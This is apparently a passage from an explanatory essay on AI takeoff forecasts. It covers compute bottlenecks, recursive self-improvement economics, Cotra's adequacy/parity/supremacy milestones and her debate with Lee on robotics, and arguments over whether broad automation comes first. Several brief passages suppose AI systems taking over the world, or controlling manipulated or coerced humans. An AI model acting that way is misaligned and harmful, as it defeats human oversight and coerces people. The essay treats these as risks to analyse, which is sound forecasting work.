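Acceleration might also stop because AI is good at improving only some parts of the software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the computation. If AI cuts the computation for one of them by a factor of 1,000 and can't improve the other, the total falls only by about half. A forecast based on r measured during the spurt would be very misleading.

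### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides the final training of its models. If the number of chips stayed fixed, a company with a hundred times as many AI researchers might only have more of them waiting to run experiments.

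How much this matters depends on how well research labour can substitute for chips. Economists often model this with the following formula, where L is labour, C is computing power for experiments and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The equal weights are illustrative.

Research output = [½L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½C^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose L and C both start at 1, and the company increases L to 100 without adding chips. If σ is 2, labour substitutes well for chips, and research output rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, output only about doubles, and even an infinite number of researchers couldn't more than double it.

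Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One of their models implies that labour and computing power are substitutes. The other, which assumes that experiments must grow with the largest AI models to stay useful, implies that they are strong complements, so adding more of one helps much less when the other is scarce. The data are therefore compatible with either a software explosion or a severe bottleneck.

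One reply to the objection is that better software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed for a test, they can run twice as many tests. This works well if small tests are informative, but badly if ideas have to be tried on the largest models, because a fixed number of chips can train only a limited number of those.

Another reply is that better researchers would waste fewer experiments. They might foresee that an idea would fail, or learn more from each result. This seems plausible, but data on human researchers can't show how much it would help, since nobody has observed a team with far better judgement than the best of them. Some improvements, such as giving a finished model better tools, also need relatively little computation, though such improvements could run out.

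A related worry is that new algorithms may only pay off with more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones, and they illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability depends on algorithms (A) and training computation (T):

Capability = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 doesn't increase capability until T rises too. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well with the chips they have, though nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

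People could also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes software gains that let a company run more AI researchers from gains that let AI do tasks only people could do before. A million AI programmers would be of limited use if the company still relied on a few hundred people to decide which experiments to run. The r formula leaves this out because it assumes that AI already does everything.

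The shortage of chips seems a good reason to expect a smaller software explosion than the simple formula gives, but its effect is too uncertain to rule one out.

### Partial automation across several sectors

Software and chip research can also help each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models the economy as a network of sectors in which progress in one can speed up research in another.

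Cunningham and colleagues apply this framework to five things that can accumulate: better algorithms, data, and computing power for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers. They use a table, or matrix, to record how strongly each one affects the growth of the others. One entry, for example, is the percentage increase in the rate of algorithmic progress when computing power for experiments rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1, which roughly means that a gain leads to a larger gain through the effects the five have on one another.

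The condition is easier to see with only two sectors, software and chip technology. Suppose the amount of AI labour depends on the efficiency of both. Let f be the percentage by which a sector's research effort rises when AI labour rises by 1%, so that f is 0 with no automation and 1 with full automation. If people's contribution stays fixed, the eigenvalue condition becomes:

(f for software × r for software) + (f for chips × r for chips) > 1

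If r for software is 1.2 and chip research is not automated, f for software would have to exceed 83% to sustain acceleration. Forethought estimates that each doubling of research inputs for chips has historically led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar, though it expects a lower figure for the cognitive part of the work alone. With r for software still at 1.2, an f of just over 31% in both sectors is enough if r for chips is 2, and just over 16% is enough if it is 5.

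Acceleration could therefore begin when AI was doing well under half the research in either sector. This supports the forecast that the stages will overlap, since growth could be speeding up before anyone could say that AI had automated either sector. But the condition only determines whether growth accelerates, and the acceleration might be quite slow because the gains from chip research take many months to arrive. The calculation also treats f as constant, but f would fall as AI labour grew if the remaining human work or the shortage of chips became a bottleneck.

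The same math applies when companies learn from each other. In Burtsev's model, two AI companies could each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, which is too low for gains to grow. If each also picked up improvements from the other at a strength of 0.4, the pair's reproduction number would be 1.1. The industry's progress could then become self-amplifying, though neither company's internal records alone would show it.

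AI companies also have an ordinary commercial feedback loop, in which better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly happening already, but expect the loops that run through the wider economy to be slower than the software loop.

### How strong the software loop is now

Two of the researchers who wrote the Cunningham et al. paper also wrote a note on it, which METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, published in July 2026. They point out that people use "recursive self-improvement" for very different things (METR, 2026). Some mean any feedback from AI to AI research, which already exists. Others mean feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, or AI that improves itself without people.

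The paper therefore asks about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without more human researchers or computing power. It happens if the product of three numbers is above 1:

return to research × increase in research effort from better AI × increase in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is similar to r. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores, and estimate the last number at 6.5. The middle number must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

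They estimate that the actual gain has been at most about 9% per point. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive, but earlier studies had found no clear gain.

ln(4) ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09

The fourfold figure is probably too high, and a gain in people's productivity overstates the gain in research because research also depends on chips. If the true figure were twofold, the result would be about 4% per point.

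The 15% threshold is uncertain too. It relies on a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times more efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research inputs have probably also been growing faster, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

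The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, the figure would be 17% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but is getting stronger. METR's note calls the calibration "very loose" and doesn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Outsiders can't tell from test scores alone whether AI progress is self-amplifying. Buying more chips also speeds up progress, and in Burtsev's model progress can become self-amplifying while it still looks ordinary. Better estimates would require figures that mostly only AI companies have, such as how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour.

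### How far research could run ahead

Forethought describes three scenarios, including a rapid one and a bumpy one. In the rapid scenario, software becomes at least a million times more efficient within months, and the resulting AI then shortens the delays in making chips and building factories. Research would be far ahead of factories at first, but perhaps not for long. In the bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows, so AI companies have to wait for better chips and more factories before progress speeds up again.

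In the gradual scenario, advances in software and chip technology aren't enough to sustain acceleration. Acceleration begins only when AI and robots can also expand chip production, starting at about the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024. AI might still automate AI research first, but that alone would not produce an intelligence explosion. The intelligence and industrial explosions would happen largely together, and outsiders would see large numbers of new factories before AI became far more capable than people.

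Even if software alone can sustain acceleration, the length of its lead depends heavily on r. If the first doubling takes four months and r is 2, the formula gives a millionfold improvement in about 14 months, probably before anyone could finish a new chip factory. If r is 1.2, the same improvement takes about two years and nine months. A factory started on the day AI took over research might open before then, even at today's construction speed.

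Even if AI progress has to wait for more chips, it may not have to wait for robots to make them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is already growing about 3.3-fold a year with people running the factories. Growth at that rate could relieve much of the shortage if it continued, but it requires money, electricity and local consent. American developers cancelled at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

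A software explosion might also do little for robotics. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely in the near term to accelerate in "narrow" abilities, such as programming, mathematics and making training more efficient, where a computer can quickly check the result. AI could become superhuman at this work and still lack the data to handle unfamiliar objects or run a building site. Research could then stay ahead of factories for much longer than robot doubling times suggest, because the doubling can't start until there are capable robots.

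## Ajeya Cotra's six milestones and Timothy B. Lee's objections

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree mainly about how long it will take to get capable robots. Cotra is a researcher at METR, and Lee is a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Both think AI could do the necessary thinking well before robots can do all the physical work. Cotra's dates put automated production about two and a half years after automated research, while Lee's answers suggest a gap of decades.

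### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) writes that people who expect powerful AI within a few years can double or triple their forecast by changing what they mean by the term. She had earlier defined fully automated AI research as the point when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. The 25% was arbitrary, so she looked for thresholds with a more natural meaning.

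Cotra defines the milestones by what would happen to a sector if people could no longer work in it. So far, output in every major sector would fall to zero. Farmers have tractors, seed drills and combine harvesters, but without people the machines would stand idle and everyone would starve. A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines can produce at least some output without people. It reaches *parity* when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing all the humans, even if humans are still better at many important tasks. It reaches *supremacy* when output would rise if the humans left.

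The two losses don't have to add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. Cotra thinks farm yields would fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, yet farming has not even reached adequacy. An AI company that would slow by 60% without its staff and by 80% without its AIs would have reached parity, but it would still depend heavily on its staff.

Chess is Cotra's example of supremacy. Someone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would use computers alone. A person paired with a computer can still draw against another computer by playing every move their own computer suggests, but then the person adds to the cost without improving the play.

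In April 2026, Cotra thought AI had probably not yet reached adequacy in AI research. If AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) replaced every researcher and engineer, she expected them to get badly stuck and progress to stop within weeks. But she would not have been totally shocked to learn that AI was already adequate, since tens of thousands of agents producing large amounts of bad code might move the field forward slightly over several years. No company would test this by handing its research to AIs that could only just manage it, so even the company's own staff could miss the milestone, and outsiders would have even less evidence.

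Parity is also hard to observe, since a company that keeps both its staff and its AIs never learns what losing either would do. Software outages and company holidays would give it only rough hints. Supremacy should be easier to notice because a company would be paying people whose work slowed it down. Outsiders might see it stop hiring researchers, unless it still used people to check the AIs' work.

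### Her dates, and the gap between them

Cotra applies the three thresholds to AI research and AI production, the two sectors she expects to set the pace for the others. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives her median dates for parity, the dates by which she thinks parity is as likely as not to have been reached. The other dates for AI research come from her rough timings.

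| Milestone | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Within a couple of years, so by about 2028 | By mid-2032 |
| Parity | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | Within a year of parity, so by about early 2031 | Mid-2032 or later |

The dates for adequacy and supremacy in production are only limits that follow from the definitions. Losing the AIs can't cut output by more than 100%, so a sector at parity must already be adequate, and supremacy can't come before parity.

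The forecast in a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is later than Cotra's for both kinds of parity. Its median is early 2031 for research and late 2034 for production, though its production milestone also includes being able to win wars. The gap between the two milestones is about two and a half years in Cotra's forecast and more than three and a half in Redwood's.

According to the same post, subtracting medians exaggerates the gap when a stage has some chance of taking very long. Suppose automating research has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five, and automating production afterwards has the same odds. The median for each stage is one year. But there is only a 36% chance that both take one year, and otherwise they take at least six years in total, so the median finishing date is six years away. The two median dates are five years apart, even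 though the second stage will probably take one year. In Redwood's own forecast, the median dates for research parity and for AI that beats top experts at all remote work are about 3.5 years apart, but the median time between them is about 1.75 years. If Cotra's uncertainty has a similar shape, she probably expects the typical gap between research and production to be well under two and a half years.

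Her forecasts may already be out of date. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored the predictions she had made in January and found AI reaching milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. AI was far ahead in mathematics but still seemed a long way from organising a wedding for 100 guests. In November, after METR inspected Anthropic, Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the findings pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. Most of this evidence concerns research and other work on computers, so it supports earlier dates for the research milestones more strongly than for the production ones.

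### How automated research would lead to automated production

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra bases her argument for such a short gap on what automated researchers would invent. At research parity, millions of researchers would in effect be working on AI instead of thousands. She expects this to speed up progress enough to reach supremacy within a year. The resulting AIs could learn new skills, including how to control robots, mine ore and make chips, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. Automating production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

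If she is right, the high cost of physical data, one of Davidson and Hadshar's reasons for expecting factories to lag, would matter much less. A robot that can learn a job from a few dozen attempts doesn't need a huge library of recordings. But her argument also assumes that research will keep accelerating after parity. If a chip shortage slowed research, AI that learns this quickly might arrive years later.

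Production parity doesn't require industry to grow, so a slow expansion of the electricity supply doesn't have to delay it. Adequacy is probably the harder requirement. If even one essential job in the chain needs a person, removing people eventually stops the whole chain, however good the AIs are at the other jobs.

Production supremacy requires such a wide range of physical and scientific skills that Cotra thinks people would by then be worse than useless at any task with a measurable physical result, such as launching a spacecraft or generating power. Every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they tried.

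### Years of progress per calendar year

Many people who expect very capable AI soon are still not worried about it. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that they expect AI to take a long time to change the physical world. To make the disagreement measurable, she uses as a baseline the average pace at which people have improved batteries, materials, robotics, spacecraft and other physical technology over about the past 20 years. She then asks how many years of progress at that pace would happen in each calendar year if AI took over all the intellectual work in these fields in 2028.

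Sceptics would put the figure at one or slightly more. On the fast view, physical technology would change little during the intelligence explosion, and then centuries of progress would follow within months or even days. On the slow view, which resembles Forethought's gradual scenario, the figure would start to rise before AI could do all of a scientist's work, but the world would still become unrecognisable within years.

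The rate of progress affects how much a small lead in AI matters. At two years of progress per calendar year, a country six months ahead in AI would be one year ahead in weapons technology, and at 200 years of progress per calendar year, it would be a century ahead.

Outsiders could track parts of this yardstick using public data, such as battery prices or the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit, though they would have to decide how to combine them. If the fast view is right, they would get little warning of automated research from it.

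### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra and Lee debated a milestone close to production adequacy. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence defined a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This standard is stricter than production adequacy, which requires only some output.

Such a population would first need to use robots to maintain its power supply, buildings and chips so that it didn't shut down. It could grow for a while by making its software more efficient and running more copies on the same chips. Eventually it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build data centres and power plants. Over longer periods it would also need substitutes for scarce materials and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

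Cotra prefers this milestone to "artificial general intelligence", which people define so loosely that some say it already exists. Self-sufficiency also matters for the risk of extinction, because AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would destroy themselves too. She thinks the danger could begin earlier, since AIs might take control while still relying on people they had manipulated or coerced.

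If AIs still depended on people to build and maintain power plants when those people died, even capable AIs might not be able to make robots quickly enough to keep the grid running. Cotra expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of becoming able to, because its companies like new technology, face little consumer regulation and could take over the work of slow suppliers. Her argument is more convincing for chip design than for mines and power plants, which need permits.

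In the debate, Cotra says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and she also calls this a 50% forecast. That sounds more cautious than her median of mid-2032 for production parity, though the two milestones are not identical. Lee gives self-sufficient AI a less than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, a median of 50 years, and a 10–20% chance of never happening.

The two agree on more than one would guess from these numbers, and Lee's objections are mostly about physical machines rather than AI's cognitive abilities. Lee had written before the debate that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. He also thinks AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. This is Davidson and Hadshar's stage of directed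 labour, except that Lee hopes people would refuse.

### Hands and touch

Today's humanoid robots can walk and dance, but Lee doubts that they can handle objects nearly as well as people. Picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force, and the human hand has many touch sensors and can move in many precise ways. The interviewer, Clara Collier, summarises a stronger version of this objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that touch is so complicated that engineers don't have sensors to record the signals people rely on, so they have no suitable data for training robots.

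Collier also gives the usual reply, that robots could use different senses from humans. A camera can't do everything an eye does, so self-driving cars add radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. A robot hand might similarly combine pressure and infrared sensors.

Cotra thinks humanoid robots are limited mainly by their AI rather than their hardware. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful almost at once. But if Brooks is right, her claim that future AI will learn from very little data does less to support her view, because a robot can't learn from a signal it never receives.

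One test would be to have a skilled person control the robot remotely. If the operator can do a job that the robot's own software can't, the robot's body is good enough for that job. If the operator fails, the result would be harder to interpret, because the operator may be unable to feel what the robot is touching.

Lee himself says that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. He is less sure that robots made of steel and plastic can ever match the human body, which heals its own cuts. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build one that can land on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird.

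Cotra replies that AI might skip conventional robots, which one of Forethought's authors also thought possible. She suggests it could instead direct laboratory work to produce tiny, partly biological devices that can copy themselves. Lee grants that clever enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades.

### Durability, and the number of robots needed

Lee puts more weight on repairs. He imagines a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs fixing after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Davidson and Hadshar think a robot could earn $240,000 a year, or about $4,600 a week. If an elbow motor failed every week and cost more than that to replace, the robot would never earn back its own price, let alone enough to buy a second robot.

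Cotra asks whether extrapolating would be right if everyone agreed that robots had good enough bodies and production was doubling every year. Lee accepts that costs fall fairly predictably once mass production starts, but he says reliability is harder to forecast. Ten years ago, software from the self-driving car company Waymo handled 99% of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

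Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots, which is close to what Cotra's doublings would produce. If factories made 10,000 humanoids this year and doubled production every year, the total would reach about ten million after ten years, pass 100 million in the 14th year and pass a billion in the 17th, ignoring robots that wear out. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the doublings have already begun and how many robots would be enough. Cotra talks of millions of bodies for a reasonably sized AI population. If ten million were enough and today's models counted as a start, ten years would be possible.

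Current growth is an unreliable basis for that calculation. Denain and Rivière point out that going from a few hundred units to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and that most buyers still want humanoids for research or marketing. But manufacturers have had little reason to invest in highly automated production lines, so growth could continue if the robots become useful.

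### The last one percent

Lee thinks humanoid robots are the wrong machines for most jobs. A simpler robot bolted to the factory floor can do 90% of the task more cheaply and with fewer breakdowns, as long as a person puts a box of parts next to it. He expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job this way, hire someone to do the rest, and expand the operation. Output could grow enormously while AI still depended completely on people.

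Cotra suggests that the people might number only in the thousands, working alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks that is far too low because the remaining tasks are scattered and need someone on site, whether at a mine in Chile, up a telephone pole or in a crawl space with fibre-optic cable. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. If the number were 30 million and machines did 99% of every job, the remaining work would add up to 300,000 full-time jobs. But one person can't do 1% of a hundred jobs in a hundred different places, so more than 300,000 people would be needed.

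Collier raises a related problem with incentives. Chip-making is valuable enough to justify training AI on its most specialised tasks, but the supply chain also relies on thousands of minor components whose production nobody has much reason to automate.

Cotra's answer is general-purpose robotics. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but AI learned to code, converse and write essays at about the same time, once companies trained it on a very broad range of material. She expects the same in physical work, with robots that can learn the obscure jobs along with the important ones. The comparison is reasonable, but there is so little data on physical work that her case again depends on AI that learns quickly.

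### Starship and Waymo

Experience has made Lee wary of forecasts like this. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of reliability problems, maintenance work and thin profits, because the hardware didn't seem to need a major breakthrough. Waymo's cars can now drive themselves, but the company still needs years to build enough of them and get permission to use them.

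Collier replies that automating a chip factory would be worth far more than delivering lunch. Cotra adds that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, so there will be strong pressure to build more factories. This weakens the comparison with Starship for the most valuable parts of the chain, though perhaps not for telephone poles. Both of Lee's cases also involve ordinary companies run by people. They are good evidence about robotics without AI much more capable than today's, but Cotra's forecast assumes that such AI will exist.

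### Tacit knowledge in chip factories

Some of what AI would need to know may not exist in writing. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much depends on tacit knowledge, learned through practice and never fully written down. For example, thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine.

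Cotra disputes the comparison because she expects AI to be working in the factories long before the people leave. Companies would train it on what the Taiwanese workers do, since automating that work would be profitable. AI might also become a good enough learner to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Trial and error is slower in a chip factory than in software. A wafer takes weeks or months to pass through all the steps, so a wrong setting can go unnoticed for a long time. AI would learn much more easily from experienced workers than by starting over without them, so it matters whether companies automate the factories while those workers are still there.

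Lee isn't sure they would gain much. Factories have presumably automated most routine tasks already, and saving the remaining wages might not make them run any faster. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more factories, and Collier notes that a shortage of trained people keeps hindering American plans to do so. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but thinks they may not be getting built because Taiwanese expertise is hard to pass on.

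That concession helps Cotra's case. If unwritten expertise limits the supply of chips, whoever captures it in software can build factories anywhere, and the reward would be enormous. But TSMC holds most of that expertise and may prefer to keep its advantage.

### What would change their minds

Collier asks what Cotra and Lee would look for over the next two or three years. Cotra wants to know why robot hands are still poor, and whether someone could build a great one for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, which should fall with experience. Otherwise, engineers are missing something more basic. She would plot the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoids made each year, and watch whether robots got better at coping with small changes in their surroundings, as Google DeepMind's robots had begun to do in 2025. If progress stagnated, she would expect self-sufficient AI to arrive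 later, at least through robots.

Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, their abilities and especially their cost and ease of repair. Rapid growth in their numbers would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still essential.

Cotra and Lee would interpret the same events differently. If chip factories filled up with fixed robot arms and driverless lorries delivered the materials, Cotra would see AI production becoming more automated and think her forecast was on track, while Lee would see the arrangement he expects to keep people in work for decades.

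Cotra also wants someone to map the whole supply chain, from mines and power plants to TSMC, and record what people and machines do at each step. Researchers could use the map to estimate how many people AI still needs, and update the estimate over time. She thinks it matters a great deal whether that number is a million or a thousand, because an AI that needed at most a few thousand people could get by with a small group who had joined it willingly or under threat.

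Outsiders could do much of this work without access to an AI company, though they would need the cooperation of a great many suppliers. They would have to find out which human jobs the machines still depended on, rather than just count employees, because a boom in chip factories could create jobs even while each chip took less human work.

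## The opposing forecast: wide automation before or alongside AI research

Cotra and Lee disagree about robots, but both think AI could do the thinking in AI production well before the physical work. Other forecasters expect AI to spread through offices, shops and factories before it takes over AI research, or at the same time. If they are right, outsiders will have plenty of warning, because the change will show up in economic statistics and in their own jobs.

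### Christiano's slow takeoff

The best-known attempt to make this forecast precise is Paul Christiano's 2018 definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. The full wording, reproduced by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, also requires an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Nobody could miss a four-year doubling, but the obvious part of the warning might last less than four years. For example, output would double if it grew by 3%, 5%, 20% and 55% in successive years, but the first two years would look ordinary.

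Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would change the economy and warfare almost as much. The most powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world already in upheaval, with most people probably alarmed. In a written debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that there will be a slightly worse AI but denies that it must have much effect. He points out that chimpanzees have most of what makes a human brain work, yet have nowhere near a tenth of our impact. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will select AI for it. Yudkowsky replies that a fairly small change to the ape brain made people better at a huge range of tasks at once, so AI developers might stumble on a similar change.

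Yudkowsky also expects regulation to keep AI's progress from showing up in economic statistics. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that does it in an hour would barely speed up its release, because testing and approval take up the rest of the time. World output could then stay on trend until an AI was powerful enough to ignore the rules. Yudkowsky does not think governments would react sensibly to a visible warning, judging by their slow response to COVID-19.

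Output can be a late warning sign even without regulation. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose AI drives 1% of output and the rest grows at 3% a year. If the AI part doubles every year, total output grows about 4% in the first year and 10% in the fourth, and by the end of the seventh it has doubled within four years, which makes this a slow takeoff. If the AI part instead grows tenfold every year, total output grows 12% in the first year, 83% in the second and more than fivefold in the third. AI would have improved steadily throughout, but anyone watching output would have had about a year's notice.

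### Where economic growth comes from

Ege Erdil expects AI to automate much of the economy before it can do all of a researcher's job, even though his version of Moravec's paradox puts the abstract parts of research among the first work to be automated. He and Matthew Barnett made this case in 2025 in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They begin with the small share of past growth that came from research and development (R&D).

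Between 1988 and 2022, output per hour of work in the United States grew about 1.9% a year. Private R&D accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of that, according to official estimates. Erdil and Barnett add about another 0.2 points for public R&D, for a total of 0.4 points, or roughly a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more machines, buildings and other capital. Much of the remainder came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

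They then compare what an economy gains from more labour and from more R&D. In the US, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, around five times the gain from 1% more R&D. Even if R&D caused all the growth that capital and labour can't explain, the gain from R&D would be about 0.3%, half the gain from labour. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett conclude that most of AI's value will come from doing ordinary jobs, and that companies will earn more by automating those than by automating R&D.

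These figures are weak evidence about the order of automation. AI might create most of its value in ordinary jobs and still automate AI research first, if that were easier or if AI companies wanted it more. Erdil and Barnett argue that companies have a weak incentive to automate research because most of the benefits go to others. Others do get most of the benefits of much R&D, but an AI company that finds a better training method can keep it secret for a while and sell the resulting model. The historical figures also come from an economy in which the number of researchers grew slowly, so they can't show what would happen if one company suddenly gained a million more.

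### Whether AI research needs broad skills

Epoch AI also argues that by the time AI could do all of a researcher's job, it would already have automated a large share of more routine jobs. Erdil and Barnett took 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that only six need nothing beyond abstract reasoning. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six. The other four included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. Erdil and Barnett then had an AI model, GPT-4.5, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations and found a similar pattern. To do all of these tasks, an AI would need to use unfamiliar software, work with colleagues, manage long projects and handle equipment.

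Medical science is a poor guide to AI research, though, because improving a training run doesn't require laboratory work such as handling tissue samples. The remaining part of Erdil and Barnett's argument is that AI researchers need the same general office skills as many other remote workers. That seems right, but jobs also differ in how reliable a worker must be and how much an employer gains by replacing one.

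*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons why AI companies might automate their own research before other remote work:

- The first AI workers may be expensive to run, so companies would use them where people cost most, and AI researchers earn very high salaries.
- Research rewards the best idea and forgives the bad ones. An AI that is brilliant one time in 50 could be a useful researcher but a dangerous surgeon.
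- Few regulations require a person to do AI research.
- AI companies understand this job better than any other and own years of records of how their staff did it.

The reply also argues that governments competing for power would favour research on AI, chips and weapons even if automating ordinary jobs added more to growth.

Erdil and Barnett also argue that a shortage of chips for experiments would keep automated research from accelerating for long. If so, AI companies might automate research first but gain only a modest lead from it. Their case against a long lead is therefore stronger than their case against research being automated first. They expect several waves of automation to displace workers on a large scale and change public opinion about AI before it transforms science, and outsiders could hardly miss these changes.

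### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, also used to think that AI would become powerful by doing ordinary work. Current models don't build up experience on a job as an employee does, and in a 2025 essay Patel expected this to keep them from replacing most office workers for years. But once developers solved the problem, he thought there could be a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Copies of one AI would do different jobs across the economy and pool what they learned, so the AI could learn thousands of careers at once. Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, quotes Patel as expecting this to work even if algorithms never improved again.

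Outsiders would see this explosion because it would happen in their workplaces. But an AI company could also use the first such learner for its own research, which would not require winning over a customer or negotiating for data. The ability Patel was waiting for could therefore speed up AI research before it changed anyone else's job.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI cannot become better than people at everything unless companies first deploy it widely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, and the argument is about what happens next. Reed observes that AI gets good at what it can practise. Programming is unusual because the text of a program is the work itself, and the internet holds a vast amount of it. For most jobs there is only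 writing *about* the work, such as biographies of presidents, which a model can read without practising the job.

Better algorithms would not help much if the necessary data don't exist. Reed doubts that simulations could replace real data, because an AI in a data centre couldn't tell whether its simulated customers or voters behaved like real ones. Some of the information doesn't exist until people react to a real product. Reed gives the example of a 12-hour board game, where strategies planned at home for weeks fail within minutes against real opponents. Automated researchers might likewise produce models that score better and better on tests but fail outside the laboratory. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code submissions that automatic graders pass on SWE-bench, a well-known programming test.

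By 2026 Patel had changed his mind, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* he answers a similar objection by arguing that AI researchers can measure general progress without leaving the data centre. They can check how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Improvements also tend to carry over from one task to others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems.

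Patel and Reed agree that better data explains much of AI's recent progress. Reed takes this as evidence that AI companies will need data from the real economy. Patel helped fund a comparison of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data contributed more than better designs to the improvement in the first stage of training. But the data had improved mainly because machine-learning researchers got better at filtering it and generating artificial examples, which automated researchers could presumably also do.

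Patel is more persuasive about the ability to learn. A company can test a learning algorithm on thousands of new games, and one that learns quickly there would probably learn faster elsewhere. Reed is more persuasive about what the AI would know on its first day in a new job. Even an excellent learner would need time in a hospital or a chip factory, because some lessons can't be learned faster than the process they concern. This suggests that some fields would be automated months or years after research, but it doesn't show that ordinary work would be automated first.

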